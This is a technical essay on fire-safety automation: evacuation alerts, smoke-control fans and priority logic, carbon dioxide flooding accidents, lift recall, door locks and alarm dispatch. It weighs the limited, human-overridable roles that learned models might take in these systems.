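A designer could leave the decision to evacuate entirely to the commander, add a model that advises the commander, or let the model start a countdown that sounds the alert unless someone cancels it. The comparison below uses the same 5,000 fires, with one true warning and 50 false ones, and assumes that a timely evacuation saves 40 lives in the one building where containment fails. The commander's response rates are guesses, chosen to show what the choice of design depends on.

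| | Manual control | Advice only | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a timely evacuation when needed | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Average lives saved | 8 | 24 | 36 |
| Share of false warnings that empty a building | No warnings | 2% | 10% |
| Needless evacuations | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Adding advice to manual control saves 16 more lives but causes one needless evacuation, which is worthwhile on almost any view. Moving from advice to a countdown saves another 12 lives but causes four more needless evacuations. This second step is a net gain only if each needless evacuation causes fewer than three deaths on average, which is probably true for many buildings.

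The countdown looks much less attractive if commanders respond well to advice. If training raised their timely responses from 60% to 85%, advice would save 34 lives, and the countdown would save only two more while causing the same four evacuations. All English fire services have reported completing such training since Grenfell. But according to the Home Office, inspectors found that some services trained staff inconsistently on cladding fires and that not all staff knew how to recognise one. If the rate of false warnings rose to 5%, the countdown would also cause 20 more needless evacuations than advice, and residents who had left their homes for no reason might ignore the next signal.

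A countdown to automatic evacuation is most useful when nobody is there to decide. At Grenfell, crews had been on site for about 20 minutes before smoke appeared in many lobbies, so the machine would have ordered an evacuation while a commander was present but had not ordered one. The machine would also need control of the sounders, which BS 8629 deliberately gives only to firefighters.

Until someone measures how often the system gives false warnings in real buildings, it is better to start with a system that advises the officer than one that sounds the alert itself. The countdown could still be useful if it passed the warning to a second officer when it ran out. At Grenfell the control room abandoned stay put 12 minutes before the commander at the scene did, so a second person may well decide differently. Crews can send the signal to selected parts of a building, so the officer could also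 start with the floors in most danger to avoid crowding the stairs.

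## Controlling fans, dampers and smoke

Everyone in a burning tower, whether they stay or leave, depends on the stairs staying free of smoke. Fans can help by making air flow towards the fire, but they can drive smoke towards people if they run on the wrong floor. The control unit initially chooses the floor automatically, and fire crews can change it when they arrive.

### How air pressure holds back smoke

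Air flows from higher pressure to lower and carries smoke with it. In stair pressurisation, a fan blows outdoor air into the staircase so air leaks out around the closed doors instead of smoke leaking in. The pressure in the stairs has to exceed the pressure on the fire floor, including the pressure added by the fire's heat. Otherwise smoke can enter the stairs as people leave that floor, according to Kidde's *VM-1 Smoke Management Application Guide*.

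Fairfax County's *Guidelines for Smoke Control Systems* (2025), which apply Virginia's building code, call for a stair pressure of 0.10 to 0.35 inches of water, or about 25 to 87 pascals (Pa), with all doors closed. The upper limit matters because most stair doors open into the stairs, so the air pushes them shut. The force needed at the handle is

F = F₀ + WAΔp / [2(W − d)],

where F₀ is the force that overcomes the door closer, W is the door's width, A is its area, Δp is the pressure difference and d is the distance from the handle to the door's edge. Take a door 0.9 metres wide and 2.1 metres high, with its handle 0.07 metres from the edge and a closer that needs 40 newtons. Opening it takes about 66 newtons at 25 Pa and 129 at 87 Pa. Fairfax County allows at most 30 pounds of force, or 133 newtons, to set a door in motion.

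Some fans adjust their speed to hold a target pressure. *How Reliable Is Your Smoke Control System* (Ferreira, 2016) warns that pressure sensors drift and that owners often fail to recalibrate them. If the target is 80 Pa and the sensor reads 20 Pa too low, the fan will produce 100 Pa, and the door in the example will take about 142 newtons to open, which might be more than some people can manage.

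Open doors cause the opposite problem. The flow through a gap is

Q = CA√(2Δp/ρ),

where A is now the area of the gap, ρ is the density of air and C, about 0.65, allows for the narrowing of the stream. With a constant flow from the fan, the pressure therefore falls with the square of the total gap area. Suppose a staircase at 50 Pa has 20 closed doors, each with gaps of 0.02 square metres. Opening one door adds almost 1.9 square metres, and the pressure falls below 2 Pa if air can escape freely from the floor beyond. Real floors resist the flow, so the fall would be smaller, but designers still have to decide how many doors they expect to be open at once.

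Zoned exhaust applies the same principle to whole floors. The *Smoke Control Manual for BACnet Systems* (2008), from the American building-controls maker KMC Controls, describes a common arrangement for tall buildings. Fans extract air from the fire floor, lowering its pressure, and blow outdoor air into the floors directly above and below. In a warehouse, where smoke collects under a high roof, fans extract it from the top while others supply fresh air near the ground.

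### The first alarm sets the mode

All this depends on knowing which floor is on fire. Suppose the burning printer on the sixth floor is next to a cable shaft with an unsealed gap. Smoke rises through the gap and sets off a detector on the seventh floor before it reaches one on the sixth. The table gives illustrative pressures relative to outdoors, in pascals.

| Location | Sixth-floor detector signals first | Seventh-floor detector signals first |
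|---|---|---|
| Eighth floor | 0 | +15 |
| Seventh floor | +15 | −15 |
| Sixth floor, on fire | −15 | +15 |
| Fifth floor | +15 | 0 |
| Stairs | +40 | +40 |

When the system picks the correct floor, the pressure on the floors directly above and below the fire is 30 Pa higher than on the fire floor, so air flows in towards the smoke. If it picks the seventh floor instead, the pressure on the fire floor is 30 Pa higher than on the seventh and 15 Pa higher than on the fifth, so the fans push smoke both up and down. A gap of 0.05 square metres would let about 14 cubic metres of smoke a minute through to the seventh floor. The fans also supply the fire with fresh air. The stairs are less protected too, because the pressure difference between them and the fire floor drops from 55 Pa to 25 Pa, or to 15 Pa if the fire's heat adds 10 Pa.

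About 40 seconds later, the sixth-floor detector activates. Under the usual American rule, its alarm appears on the panel but the fans do not change. *Smoke Control and Fire Control System Differences*, a page from an equipment manual, says that NFPA 92A, an older American smoke control standard, requires the first signal to set the mode. Fairfax County's inspectors test how automatic systems respond to the first alarm.

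The rule assumes that the first alarm comes from the fire and later ones from smoke that has spread. *System Design Parameters*, another manual page, explains that responding to later alarms could defeat a strategy already in progress. If the system were correctly extracting from the sixth floor and then began extracting from the seventh as well, both floors would be at −15 Pa, with no pressure difference to keep smoke from spreading between them. Changing modes also takes time. KMC Controls allows 60 seconds for a fan and 75 for a damper to confirm that it has carried out a command, and until then some equipment may be in the old mode and some in the new.

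A rough calculation shows why following every alarm would be worse. Suppose the first detector is on the correct floor in 950 of 1,000 fires. Suppose also that a detector on another floor later operates in 40% of those 950 fires, because smoke spreads, and in 90% of the other 50. Following the later alarm would correct the mode in 45 fires and make it wrong in 380. These rates are guesses, but if the 40% and 90% held, following later alarms would be better only if the first detector were wrong in more than about 30% of fires.

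Manual call points are even less reliable for locating a fire, since people often operate one on their way out. Both KMC Controls and *System Design Parameters* advise against using them to choose a smoke zone. In the Los Angeles matrix of 2002, however, a call point starts smoke extraction on its own floor. Someone who fled a fire on the sixth floor and operated a call point on the fifth could therefore start the fans on the wrong floor.

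### What the firefighters' panel can command

In the cable-shaft example, the commander can correct the mode by hand. Section 909.16.3 of the International Building Code, the model code that most American states adapt, sets which commands take priority. Massachusetts has adopted the section in *Fire-fighter's smoke control panel*, part of the Code of Massachusetts Regulations. Each fan that other building controls can also operate has a switch with the positions ON, AUTO and OFF, and each such damper has one with the positions OPEN, AUTO and CLOSE.

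A command from this panel takes priority over any automatic or manual command from elsewhere in the building. Other controls can operate the equipment only when its switch is set to AUTO. The last position of each switch prevails, so if one officer turns a fan on and another later turns it off, the fan stays off until someone moves the switch again. Control actions must never require the system to be in more than one configuration at once.

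The switches can stay in AUTO while the system responds to an alarm, but the panel must still show what the equipment is doing. A green lamp means a fan is on or a damper is open, red means off or closed, and amber means a fault. From these lamps, the commander could see that the seventh floor's exhaust fan was running, but not that a detector there had operated first or that the system was not responding to the sixth.

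A tower with hundreds of fans and dampers would need a confusing number of switches. The code therefore lets the local authority approve a single control for a whole smoke zone, or a computer that accepts commands in plain English. KMC Controls recommends one rotary switch for each zone, with positions such as "pressurize" and "exhaust". The commander could then use two switches to reverse the two floors' modes, without working out which dampers belong together.

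### How software ranks the commands

Many building controllers communicate through BACnet, a standard that lets equipment from different makers exchange commands. Each controlled device can have 16 command slots, ranked by priority from 1 (highest) to 16. According to the OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization*, the device follows the highest-priority command present and uses a default value if all slots are empty. Slot 1 is for manual life-safety commands and slot 2 for automatic ones. Chipkin's *What is a BACnet priority array?* lists slot 5 for critical equipment control and slot 8 for a building operator.

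Here is how the list could work for the sixth floor's exhaust fan, which an operator has switched off for the night.

| Slot | Before the fire | After the alarm | Firefighter selects OFF | Switch returns to AUTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, firefighters' panel | Empty | Empty | Off | Empty |
| 2, automatic smoke control | Empty | On | On | On |
| 8, building operator | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 16, daily schedule | On | On | On | On |
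| **What the fan does** | **Off** | **On** | **Off** | **On** |

The firefighter's command takes priority over the automatic one but does not erase it, so when the switch returns to AUTO, the fan immediately follows the command in slot 2 again. If software has changed that command in the meantime, the fan may not return to what it was doing before the firefighter took over.

The ranking works only if programmers use the correct slots. In KMC Controls' software, a command with no stated priority goes into slot 9. If a programmer forgot to specify slot 2 for a smoke-control command, the operator's "off" command in slot 8 would override it and keep the exhaust fan off, even during a fire. The manual reserves slots 3 to 16 for comfort and energy programs, and the software lets an administrator limit the highest-priority slot that each user can write to.

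A learned model should have a similar limit, because if it could write to slot 1, it could overwrite a firefighter's command. If it wrote to slot 3, its commands would also rank below those of the fixed logic, but then it could never correct a mode that the first alarm had set in slot 2. To allow that correction, designers would have to give the model access to slot 2 and decide when its command may replace the fixed logic's.

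### When equipment protects itself

Fans and ducts often have devices that stop them before they are damaged. For example, a freeze thermostat stops a fan that is drawing in air cold enough to burst a water coil. Under the Massachusetts text, the firefighters' panel must be able to override freeze thermostats, duct smoke detectors, high-temperature cut-outs and similar devices. The only exception is power disconnects that the electrical code requires.

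*Firefighter Smoke Control Station*, from a manufacturer's guide based on the older NFPA 92A, makes wider exceptions. It lets the panel override everything except controls that guard against electrical overload, protect people or prevent major damage to the system. A high-temperature cut-out might count as preventing major damage. If so, a firefighter could not restart the fan from the panel under this guide, but could under the rule with narrower exceptions.

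KMC Controls chooses which safety devices a smoke control system should bypass according to what each device protects. Its manual has the system bypass freeze thermostats and duct smoke detectors as soon as smoke control begins, because the fan "must run to failure". But it forbids bypassing motor overload protection or the limit on duct pressure, since a burst duct would probably end smoke control.

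This distinction makes sense for the freeze thermostat and the pressure limit. Fairfax County requires smoke control to last for 20 minutes or 1.5 times the required escape time, whichever is longer. A fan that fails after 25 minutes has met the 20-minute minimum, but one that stops at the first high temperature reading may not run long enough. Bypassing the duct smoke detector is harder to justify. In Fairfax County, a fan that pressurises a lift shaft must stop when its own detector senses smoke, because otherwise it would blow smoke into the shaft. A firefighter may have good reason to override the detector, perhaps after seeing that the air intake is clear, but an automatic bypass would remove the protection before anyone had checked the intake.

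Some protective devices can override the firefighters' panel. *Smoke Control* (Hauf, 2021) describes a combined fire and smoke damper that crews can reopen remotely after it has closed, but only up to a certain temperature. Above that, the damper's own sensor keeps it shut, even if the commander turns the switch to OPEN and slot 1 contains the correct command.

This is likely to happen in the very fires where crews need the duct. Fire dampers close at 286°F (141°C) or less, while Hauf expects the inside of a duct to reach around 400°F (204°C) under standard test conditions. He notes that the International Building Code prohibits fire dampers where they would interfere with smoke control. He proposes leaving the damper out and using ductwork that resists fire from inside and outside, so that fire still cannot spread through the opening in the wall.

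The panel would eventually show the problem. KMC Controls' system signals a fault if a damper has not confirmed its position within 75 seconds, and Fairfax County allows up to 200 seconds. A crew could wait over three minutes for smoke to clear before learning that the command had failed.

### Letting the system adapt

A smoke control system can adapt during a fire without a learned model. In a road or rail tunnel, engineers may want the air to stand still along the tunnel's length beneath an extraction point, so that smoke collects there and does not spread. According to *Efficiency of a smoke curtain in a ventilated tunnel* (2026), most systems that do this use PID control. A PID controller measures the error, e, which is the difference between the actual air speed and the target, and sets the fans according to

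u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃(de/dt).

The three terms respond to the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the constants K₁, K₂ and K₃. A simpler form of adaptation uses thresholds. *Integrated CFD and Agent-Based Modelling of Fire Ventilation and Evacuation* (Plavčko, Gallik and colleagues, 2025) simulated fires of 10, 20 and 30 megawatts in a 600-metre railway tunnel. Its adaptive ventilation started when carbon monoxide exceeded 500 parts per million or visibility fell below 10 metres.

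So far, learned models have been used more to predict fires than to control fans. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *AIoT-powered fire safety* (August 2026) describes a neural network that turns scattered sensor readings into a temperature map and forecasts how the map will change over the next 60 seconds. In simulations and real experiments, the map was 93% accurate and the forecast 92%, and each took under half a second to calculate. Users can also issue commands to equipment from the display that shows the map, but the reported tests measured only the predictions.

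A 60-second forecast leaves little time to act. If a damper takes the full 75 seconds that KMC Controls allows, it will still be moving when the forecast period ends. The network forecasts temperature, but the choice of smoke zone also depends on pressure and airflow. A controller also needs to predict what would happen under each possible fan setting, which is harder than predicting what will happen if nothing changes.

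Tunnels are closer to automatic control. *Application of artificial intelligence to tunnel fire monitoring and early warning systems*, a January 2026 review by Li, Ren and colleagues, describes AI-based systems, including one in Shanghai, that start ventilation and sprinklers automatically. The researchers report that this cuts response delays by more than half compared with manual operation. But fixed logic triggered by an ordinary detector would also be faster than a person, so the comparison does not show what the AI adds. The review lists using reinforcement learning to coordinate equipment as future work. It also reports that models developed for road tunnels lose 15% to 20% of their accuracy in railway tunnels, which suggests that a model trained on one office tower might do poorly in another.

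Reinforcement learning has been developed further for mines. In *Intelligent decision-making for mine ventilation systems*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2026) represent a mine's airways as a graph and train a model to control the ventilation within safety constraints. A building has a similar network of rooms, shafts and ducts, but a model can learn from far more real data in a mine, which is ventilated every day, than in a building, where fires are rare.

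Adapting would help most in cases like the cable-shaft fire. A later alarm is weak evidence that the first one was misleading, but a system could combine it with temperature readings. Suppose the floor with the later alarm is also clearly hotter in 90% of the fires where the first detector was wrong, but in only 2% of those where it was right. In the same 1,000 fires, a system that changed modes only when both signs were present would correct about 40 wrong modes and wrongly change about 8 right ones. Following every later alarm would correct about 45 but wrongly change about 380. If the system corrected the mode two minutes into the fire, instead of a commander doing so after ten, about 110 cubic metres less smoke would pass through the gap.

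That rule needs only a temperature sensor on each floor and one more row in the matrix, not a learned model. A learned model might do better where the evidence is less clear, for example when the fire is inside a shaft and several floors are equally warm. Nobody has yet published a test of a learned model that changes smoke zones in a real building.

This flexibility could endanger firefighters. Suppose the system is correctly extracting smoke from the sixth floor while a crew searches the seventh, where higher pressure keeps smoke out. If a model wrongly switches extraction to the seventh floor, smoke will flow towards the crew. The lamps on the panel will change, but the commander may miss this while looking at a floor plan or talking on the radio. Under the first-alarm rule, even a wrong mode is stable, so the crew can plan around it once the commander has recognised it.

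Partial overrides would become riskier too. A commander might turn off one fan because it was drawing flames towards a crew, and leave the others in AUTO. Under the first-alarm rule, the others would carry on as before, but an adaptive controller could compensate by speeding up another fan, which might draw the flames back towards the crew.

A reasonable compromise is to let the system adapt only until crews take over. The panel in *Firefighter Smoke Control Station* has a master key switch that enables its controls. Turning the key could also freeze the automatic mode, so that the model could then recommend changes but not make them. In the First Interstate fire, the first chief arrived about ten minutes after the first detector operated, so such a system would have had time to correct an early mistake. The panel would also need to show the current mode, the alarm that triggered it and any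 change since, so that the commander would know the reason for the setting.

### When the system becomes too complex

Each added choice also makes a system harder to test. In a building with 20 zones, the first-alarm rule produces 20 configurations, one for each zone where a fire might start, and inspectors can try them all. If the system may switch once to a different zone, they also have 380 possible changes to check. If a model may set each zone to pressurise, exhaust, purge or off, there are 4²⁰ configurations, or about a trillion.

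A command is also more likely to fail the more parts it has to pass through. If each part works 99% of the time, the command succeeds about 90% of the time with ten parts and about 61% with 50. KMC Controls therefore recommends keeping the number of parts in series low. Ferreira reports finding smoke control systems that owners had disconnected because "no one really understood how it functioned".

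Berlin Brandenburg Airport is the best-known case of a smoke control system that was too complex for its builders to make work. The airport was due to open on 3 June 2012, but its operator cancelled the opening less than four weeks beforehand because the automatic fire protection system was not ready. The system had to coordinate fans, dampers, doors and fresh-air openings across a very large terminal. In parts of the building, the designers also wanted it to draw hot smoke, which naturally rises, down into ducts beneath the floor.

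The operator had hoped to open on time by posting staff to work some of the doors by hand. In a fire, those staff would have had to know which doors to open for that zone and coordinate with fans they could not see. Engineers later divided the largest extraction system into smaller ones that they could control separately. The airport opened on 31 October 2020, eight years late. Serious faults in the terminal's cabling and other equipment also contributed to the delay. The smoke control system contained no learned model, which shows that fixed logic can also become too complicated to test.

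## Releasing extinguishing gas, recalling lifts and unlocking doors

Fire crews can switch off a fan running on the wrong floor, but they cannot reverse a gas release, and a wrong command to a lift or lock can trap someone within seconds. Gas systems, lifts and locks therefore need physical safeguards that work regardless of the software's commands.

### Flooding a room with gas

Water can ruin electrical switchgear and works poorly on burning petrol. Owners often protect rooms containing either with a "total flooding" system, which fills the whole room with gas. Carbon dioxide puts out a fire mainly by cooling the flame, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's review *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant*. The gas leaves no residue and does not conduct electricity, but even the lowest concentration designers use, 34%, is lethal. Above 17%, people lose control of their actions,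 fall unconscious and die within a minute of first inhaling it.

Carbon dioxide at a concentration of 34% is toxic in itself, as well as reducing the oxygen in the air. The air still contains about 14% oxygen at that level, roughly as much as after a discharge of argon or nitrogen, which installers may use in occupied rooms. They may also use halocarbon gases such as FM-200 there. FM-200 puts out many ordinary fires at about 7%, and animal tests found no harmful effect on the heart at 9%. People should still leave before it discharges, because flames break it down into toxic hydrogen fluoride.

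NFPA 12, the American standard for carbon dioxide systems, now bars new total flooding systems from normally occupied rooms, with some exceptions. But people may still enter a "normally unoccupied" room occasionally for brief periods, as ORR Protection's *Fire Suppression Bulletin* (2019) defines the term. The people who do are often maintenance workers. EPA found records of 51 carbon dioxide accidents from 1975 to the late 1990s, which killed 72 people and injured 145. Maintenance and testing were the largest cause. The count leaves out discharges that hurt nobody, so it can't be used to estimate how often a discharge causes injury.

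In a common American design, the room has two groups of detectors. A signal from one group sounds an alarm, and a signal from the other confirms the fire. The control unit then closes the dampers, sounds a separate discharge alarm and starts a countdown of up to 60 seconds before the gas flows. The countdown has to suit the room, because someone who takes ten seconds to react and walks at 1.2 metres per second covers only 18 metres in 25 seconds.

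| Control | Effect |
|---|---|
| Manual release | Starts the release, usually after the same countdown |
| Abort switch | Delays the release for as long as someone holds it |
| Emergency stop | Stops the release if someone operates it before the gas flows |
| Lock-out valve | Blocks the pipe, so no command can send gas into the room |

ORR Protection, which installs these systems, says that a worker who sets one off by accident must know to hold the abort switch down. The switch is usually inside the room near the exit, so the person holding it has to stay close to where the gas will discharge. The company's manual release requires a push and then a pull, which makes an accidental release less likely.

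In the act-or-wait formula, the harm from a needless release depends mostly on whether anyone is in the room. A release into an empty room means refilling the cylinders and losing some production, but a release into an occupied room may kill someone. At sea, the crew can check first, and international rules generally forbid automatic release into whole compartments, according to the EPA. The US Coast Guard also requires two separate manual controls. Automatic release is easier to justify where fires are frequent and the gas covers only a machine. A typical aluminium plant has about one fire a week, and one aluminium company's carbon dioxide systems discharge about 600 times a year.

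### Two fatal discharges

On 28 July 1998, 13 workers were switching off equipment for maintenance in an electrical building at a federal laboratory in Idaho. To protect them, staff had used the control unit's software to disable the carbon dioxide release. One worker asked whether they should also remove the electric valve actuators from the cylinders, and colleagues assured him that disabling the release in software was enough. The gas then discharged without an alarm, and within seconds nobody could see. Eight people got out. Rescuers brought out the other five unconscious, and one of them died, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Type A Accident Investigation Board Report* (1998).

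The system should have given about 55 seconds' warning, 30 from a delay in the software and 25 from a mechanical device in the pipework. The fault bypassed the software delay and its alarm. The investigators believed the mechanical delay worked, so the workers would have had about 25 seconds to leave but did not know it. A pressure switch on the pipe could have sounded an alarm as soon as gas entered the pipe. The 1971 design included such switches, but nobody installed them.

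The Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory's *Identification of the Specific Mechanism* (1999) traced the discharge to a design defect in the control unit. When the mains power went off, the voltage to the unit's processor briefly fell too low, and the processor produced stray electrical pulses. Some of these pulses imitated a release command while the release circuit still had enough power to open the valves. Testers cut the power to units of this type more than 1,000 times, and valves fired on more than 30 occasions.

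A fault this rare is hard to find by ordinary testing. If each power cut had a 3% chance of releasing gas, ten cuts in a row would release none about three-quarters of the time. This system had lost mains power ten times in the previous 16 months without a discharge, according to the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory's *Review of the Code Compliance, Design, and Installation* (1999). Two American testing organisations had also approved the control unit.

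The federal investigators concluded that the rules required a physical lock-out, which could have prevented the accident. The company that ran the laboratory replied that the rules did not require one, because nobody was working on the gas system itself and the workers knew how it operated. Whoever was right about the rules, the investigators had the better practical argument, because a closed valve would have held back the gas however the control unit failed. They also preferred a valve to removing the electric actuators, which would have prevented this discharge but left other ways of starting one.

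An employee of a New York securities firm was working late in a vault when security staff locked it at 7:10 p.m. The employee apparently tried to telephone for help and, about 25 minutes later, operated a manual fire alarm device. It released carbon dioxide at once, and the employee died, according to *Total Flooding Carbon Dioxide (CO2) Fire Extinguishing System*, a bulletin from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator.

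The firm had expected employees to operate the device on their way out and shut the door behind them, so an interlock held back the gas while the door was open. In this case the door was already shut, and nothing delayed the gas. OSHA recommends that a release device inside a vault work only if the door is open, and that the system then hold back the gas until someone closes it. That would have saved this employee. But a closed door does not prove that a room is empty, so OSHA also suggests sign-in logs, video surveillance and a check that everyone has left.

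### Blocking the pipe

Japan changed its rules after a series of accidents between December 2020 and April 2021. In the last one, six men were replacing ceiling panels in a basement car park in Tokyo when the shutters closed automatically and carbon dioxide filled the space. Four died, according to Firefighter Close Calls' *Unusual fire related deaths of 4 people*.

Since April 2023, new automatic carbon dioxide systems in Japan have needed an emergency stop and at least two signals to start, according to the City of Yokohama's *The technical standards for carbon dioxide fire extinguishing equipment have changed* (2022). Owners of existing systems had until 31 March 2024 to fit a shut-off valve. Inagi City's *To everyone who has installed carbon dioxide fire extinguishing equipment* says the valve must be closed while anyone is in the protected area and open at other times. An automatic system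 must also be in manual mode while anyone is inside.

The two-signal rule protects against one faulty detector, but dust from ceiling work could set off two, and in Idaho no detector signalled. A closed lock-out valve would protect people in both cases, but someone may forget to reopen it and leave the room without fire protection. NFPA (2019) therefore requires the valve to be supervised on both manual and automatic carbon dioxide systems, normally by a signal at the control unit when it is closed.

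The valve matters for less toxic gases too. NFPA (2024) lets designers omit the countdown where a delay would make a fire more dangerous, such as in rooms where machines fill aerosol cans, but they must then provide a supervised valve that locks out the system whenever anyone is inside. Replacing the carbon dioxide would remove more of the danger. Moon reports in *Preventing 'Carbon Dioxide Suffocation'... Expanding Fire Extinguishing Agents That Put Out Fires* that South Korea's government has announced a plan to allow lower-risk agents, such as inert gases, in indoor stores of petrol and other hazardous materials.

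A learned model would be most useful for finding people in the room. EPA describes an insurer's suggestion for a delay that operates only when someone is in the protected area. A camera model could extend that delay while a person is still walking to the door, or show a guard the picture before the gas flows. However, it should not be able to shorten the countdown, silence the alarm or open the lock-out valve. If someone were inside during one in 20 discharges and the model missed 5% of these people, perhaps because they had collapsed behind a cabinet, it would wrongly classify the room as empty in one of every 400 discharges.

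### Recalling lifts and using them to evacuate

A lift can take people straight to a fire, as happened to the maintenance worker in the First Interstate tower. Automatic recall is meant to prevent this. Once recall starts, the call buttons no longer work, and passengers cannot stop the lift before it reaches the designated level. A firefighter can also start the recall with a key in the lobby.

Another key switch, inside the car, then lets the firefighter control the lift, which responds only to the buttons in that car. On arrival, the doors open only while the firefighter holds down the "open" button. If smoke shows through the gap, the firefighter lets go and the doors close again. A helmet symbol in the car flashes if a detector senses smoke in the lift shaft or machinery space, where heat or water could disable the lift.

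Recall also takes the lift away from people who cannot use the stairs. This is a serious problem in buildings such as Gabriel House, an assisted living facility in Fall River, Massachusetts, where most residents had limited mobility, cognitive impairments or both. A fire there on 13 July 2025 killed ten people and injured more than 30, according to Rhode Island PBS's *Medical Oxygen, Smoking Materials May Have Caused Gabriel House Fire, Investigators Say*. An automatic alarm called the fire service shortly after 9:30 pm, the city's fire chief said in GBH's *Nine deaths in fire at Fall River assisted living facility* (2025). The fire department had 33 firefighters there within 15 minutes, while national standards call for 42 within ten, according to Ocean State Media's *Fall River fire report*.

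People told MassLive, a local news site, that the lift was often out of service for weeks or months, most recently for more than six months. During these outages, third-floor residents who could not use the stairs were effectively stuck. Snowdy, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) write in the robotics paper *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* that many victims could not get through the narrow hallways once the main lift had failed, but they do not say when it failed. If it was already out of service when the fire started, better control software would have made no difference. A working lift might not have helped either, because smoke in a lift lobby would normally have triggered a recall.

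Some very tall American buildings have lifts designed for evacuation, with smoke-protected lobbies, standby power and shafts that keep out sprinkler water. In "occupant evacuation operation", a fire alarm sends these lifts to the fire floor and the two floors above and below it to take people directly to the exit level. Someone at the fire command centre can also select floors by hand, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Recent NFPA 72 Changes on Sprinklers, Fans, CO & Emergency Communications*. The operation ends when smoke in a lift lobby, shaft or machinery space triggers a recall, or a firefighter starts one with the key.

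A recall can end the service at any moment, so the order in which the lift serves the floors matters. Suppose one lift carries two wheelchair users at a time, each round trip takes 90 seconds, and smoke triggers a recall after six minutes. The lift can make four trips and bring down eight people, so if 12 are waiting, four remain upstairs. A learned model could count the people in each lobby through cameras, forecast where smoke will arrive first and send the lift there before other floors.

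The model should not be able to cancel a recall, override either key or control the door interlocks, which keep the lift from moving unless the landing doors are shut and locked. With these limits, someone could still miss the last trip down if the model chose the wrong floor, but the model could not keep a lift in service after a detector had sensed smoke in a lobby.

### Unlocking doors

An electromagnetic lock holds a door shut only while current flows through it. On exit routes, the fire alarm normally cuts the current, and a power failure also unlocks the door. Loss of power should therefore unlock an exit, but it must never release extinguishing gas, as it did in Idaho.

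Stair doors need to open from both sides, because people who meet smoke on the way down may have to go back onto a floor. American rules generally require this for stairs serving more than four storeys. One way to comply is an automatic release that unlocks every door in the staircase when the fire alarm starts (NFPA, 2022).

The Idaho accident also showed how doors can delay a rescue. Breathing apparatus was in a van behind an electric garage door, which would not open because the maintenance work had cut its power. The manual chain did not work either, and the van arrived 13 minutes after the gas discharged. Meanwhile, rescuers reached one unconscious worker through a normally locked door only because its lock was broken, according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

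Some shops and care homes use delayed exits to deter theft or stop residents from wandering. Pushing the door for up to three seconds sounds a local alarm and starts a timer that unlocks the door after 15 seconds, or 30 if the local authority approves. Staff cannot cancel the release from the security desk. A fire alarm or power failure removes the delay, but someone who finds a fire before the detectors do still has to wait. A camera model that recognised flames or a crowd at the door could remove the delay sooner. The model should only be able to unlock the door, and a relay connected directly to the fire alarm should still cut the lock's current if the model fails.

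Robots could also open doors for people who are leaving. Snowdy and colleagues built one that presses the button of a powered door and gives way to people nearby. It succeeded in 68 of 75 trials with the real robot and 29 of 30 in simulation. In two of the failures, a person was holding the door partly open, but the robot classified it as closed and tried to press the button. None of the trials involved smoke or a crowd, and a robot that stopped in a doorway could block the exit.

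In a psychiatric unit, unlocking every door on an alarm could let a patient wander into danger, and in a maternity ward it could help someone abduct a baby. Anyone could unlock the doors by operating a manual call point. American codes therefore let some hospital doors stay locked during an alarm, provided that staff can open them at all times. Patients then depend on a staff member being there to unlock the doors.

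Prison officers usually decide when to unlock cells during a fire. In many higher-security American prisons, even the smallest shift must be able to release the required locks within two minutes. At ten seconds a lock, one officer with a key could open 12 cells in that time, so a wing of 60 would need five officers or a remote release. Officers could use a learned model to predict which cells smoke will reach first and to identify which corridor is clear. The model should not unlock cells by itself, because a false alarm could bring violent prisoners together, and it should never be able to block an officer's release command. Officers also need keys that still open the locks if the electronics fail.

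## Alerting and dispatching the fire service

A control unit can sound alarms, run fans and unlock doors by itself, but a serious fire also needs firefighters. The request for them usually passes through a supervising station and a dispatch centre, and a person or program at either can delay the request, change it or decide not to send anyone.

### From the control unit to a crew

When the burning printer on the sixth floor sets off a detector, a transmitter in the building sends the alarm to the supervising station. American rules allow 90 seconds from the start of the alarm signal until the station displays and records it, according to committee papers in NFPA (2022). For one-way radio transmitters, which get no reply from the station, the station must record only 90% of alarms within 90 seconds and 99% within three minutes.

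An operator then telephones the dispatch centre, where a dispatcher types the details into computer-aided dispatch software and alerts a crew. SecurityInfoWatch's *5 Years In, ASAP Still Easing ECC Call Burden in Anoka County* reports that operators sometimes need as many as five calls to pass on everything the dispatcher needs. Some of what the operator reads out, such as the number an installer gave to a circuit, is useless to a crew. One proposal in the committee papers would put the type of alarm first, in plain language, followed by the address and any instructions for crews. Circuit numbers would come last, and only from panels that cannot send anything better.

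Later signals from the same building also matter, because a second or third alarm may be the first sign that a fire is spreading. Security Sales & Integration's *Proposed NFPA 72 Changes Address Remote Programming, DACT* describes a proposal under which the station would keep forwarding these signals unless the dispatch centre asked it to stop, for up to an hour. Stopping them would reduce telephone traffic. In the First Interstate tower, however, alarms spread from the 12th floor to every floor up to the 30th in about six minutes, and a dispatcher who had stopped the signals after the first would have missed this.

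### Sending the alarm as data

A direct data link from the supervising station to the dispatch software removes most of the telephone calls. The American version, the Automated Secure Alarm Protocol (ASAP), sends the customer's name, the address and the alarm type. In Champaign County, Illinois, the message alerts dispatch staff, who then send the crews (City of Champaign, *METCAD 9-1-1 Enhances Efficiency with Implementation of ASAP to PSAP*, 2024), so a person still makes the dispatch decision.

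A presenter told Hawaiian officials that ASAP saves more than two minutes on average, according to the Hawaii Department of Accounting and General Services' *Joint Committee Meeting March 12 2026 Minutes* (2026). The Monitoring Association, the trade body behind the service, says it saved 24,462 minutes in Riverside, California, in 2024. That total is 12,231 alarms multiplied by an assumed two minutes, so it is not further evidence of a two-minute saving. The trade magazine SDM gives an industry estimate of two to eight minutes per alarm. At that rate, the dispatch centre in its report, which handled 4,161 alarm notifications in 2025, would save 139 to 555 hours a year.

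These figures cover burglar and medical alarms as well as fire alarms, and saving staff time does not always save time for the crew. If the dispatcher sends an engine after the first call and uses the next two to find out which entrance is open, a data link does not make the engine leave any sooner. Under the American time allowances, the signal has 90 seconds to reach the station, so the link could at best cut the time to notify the dispatch centre from about three minutes to about a minute and a half.

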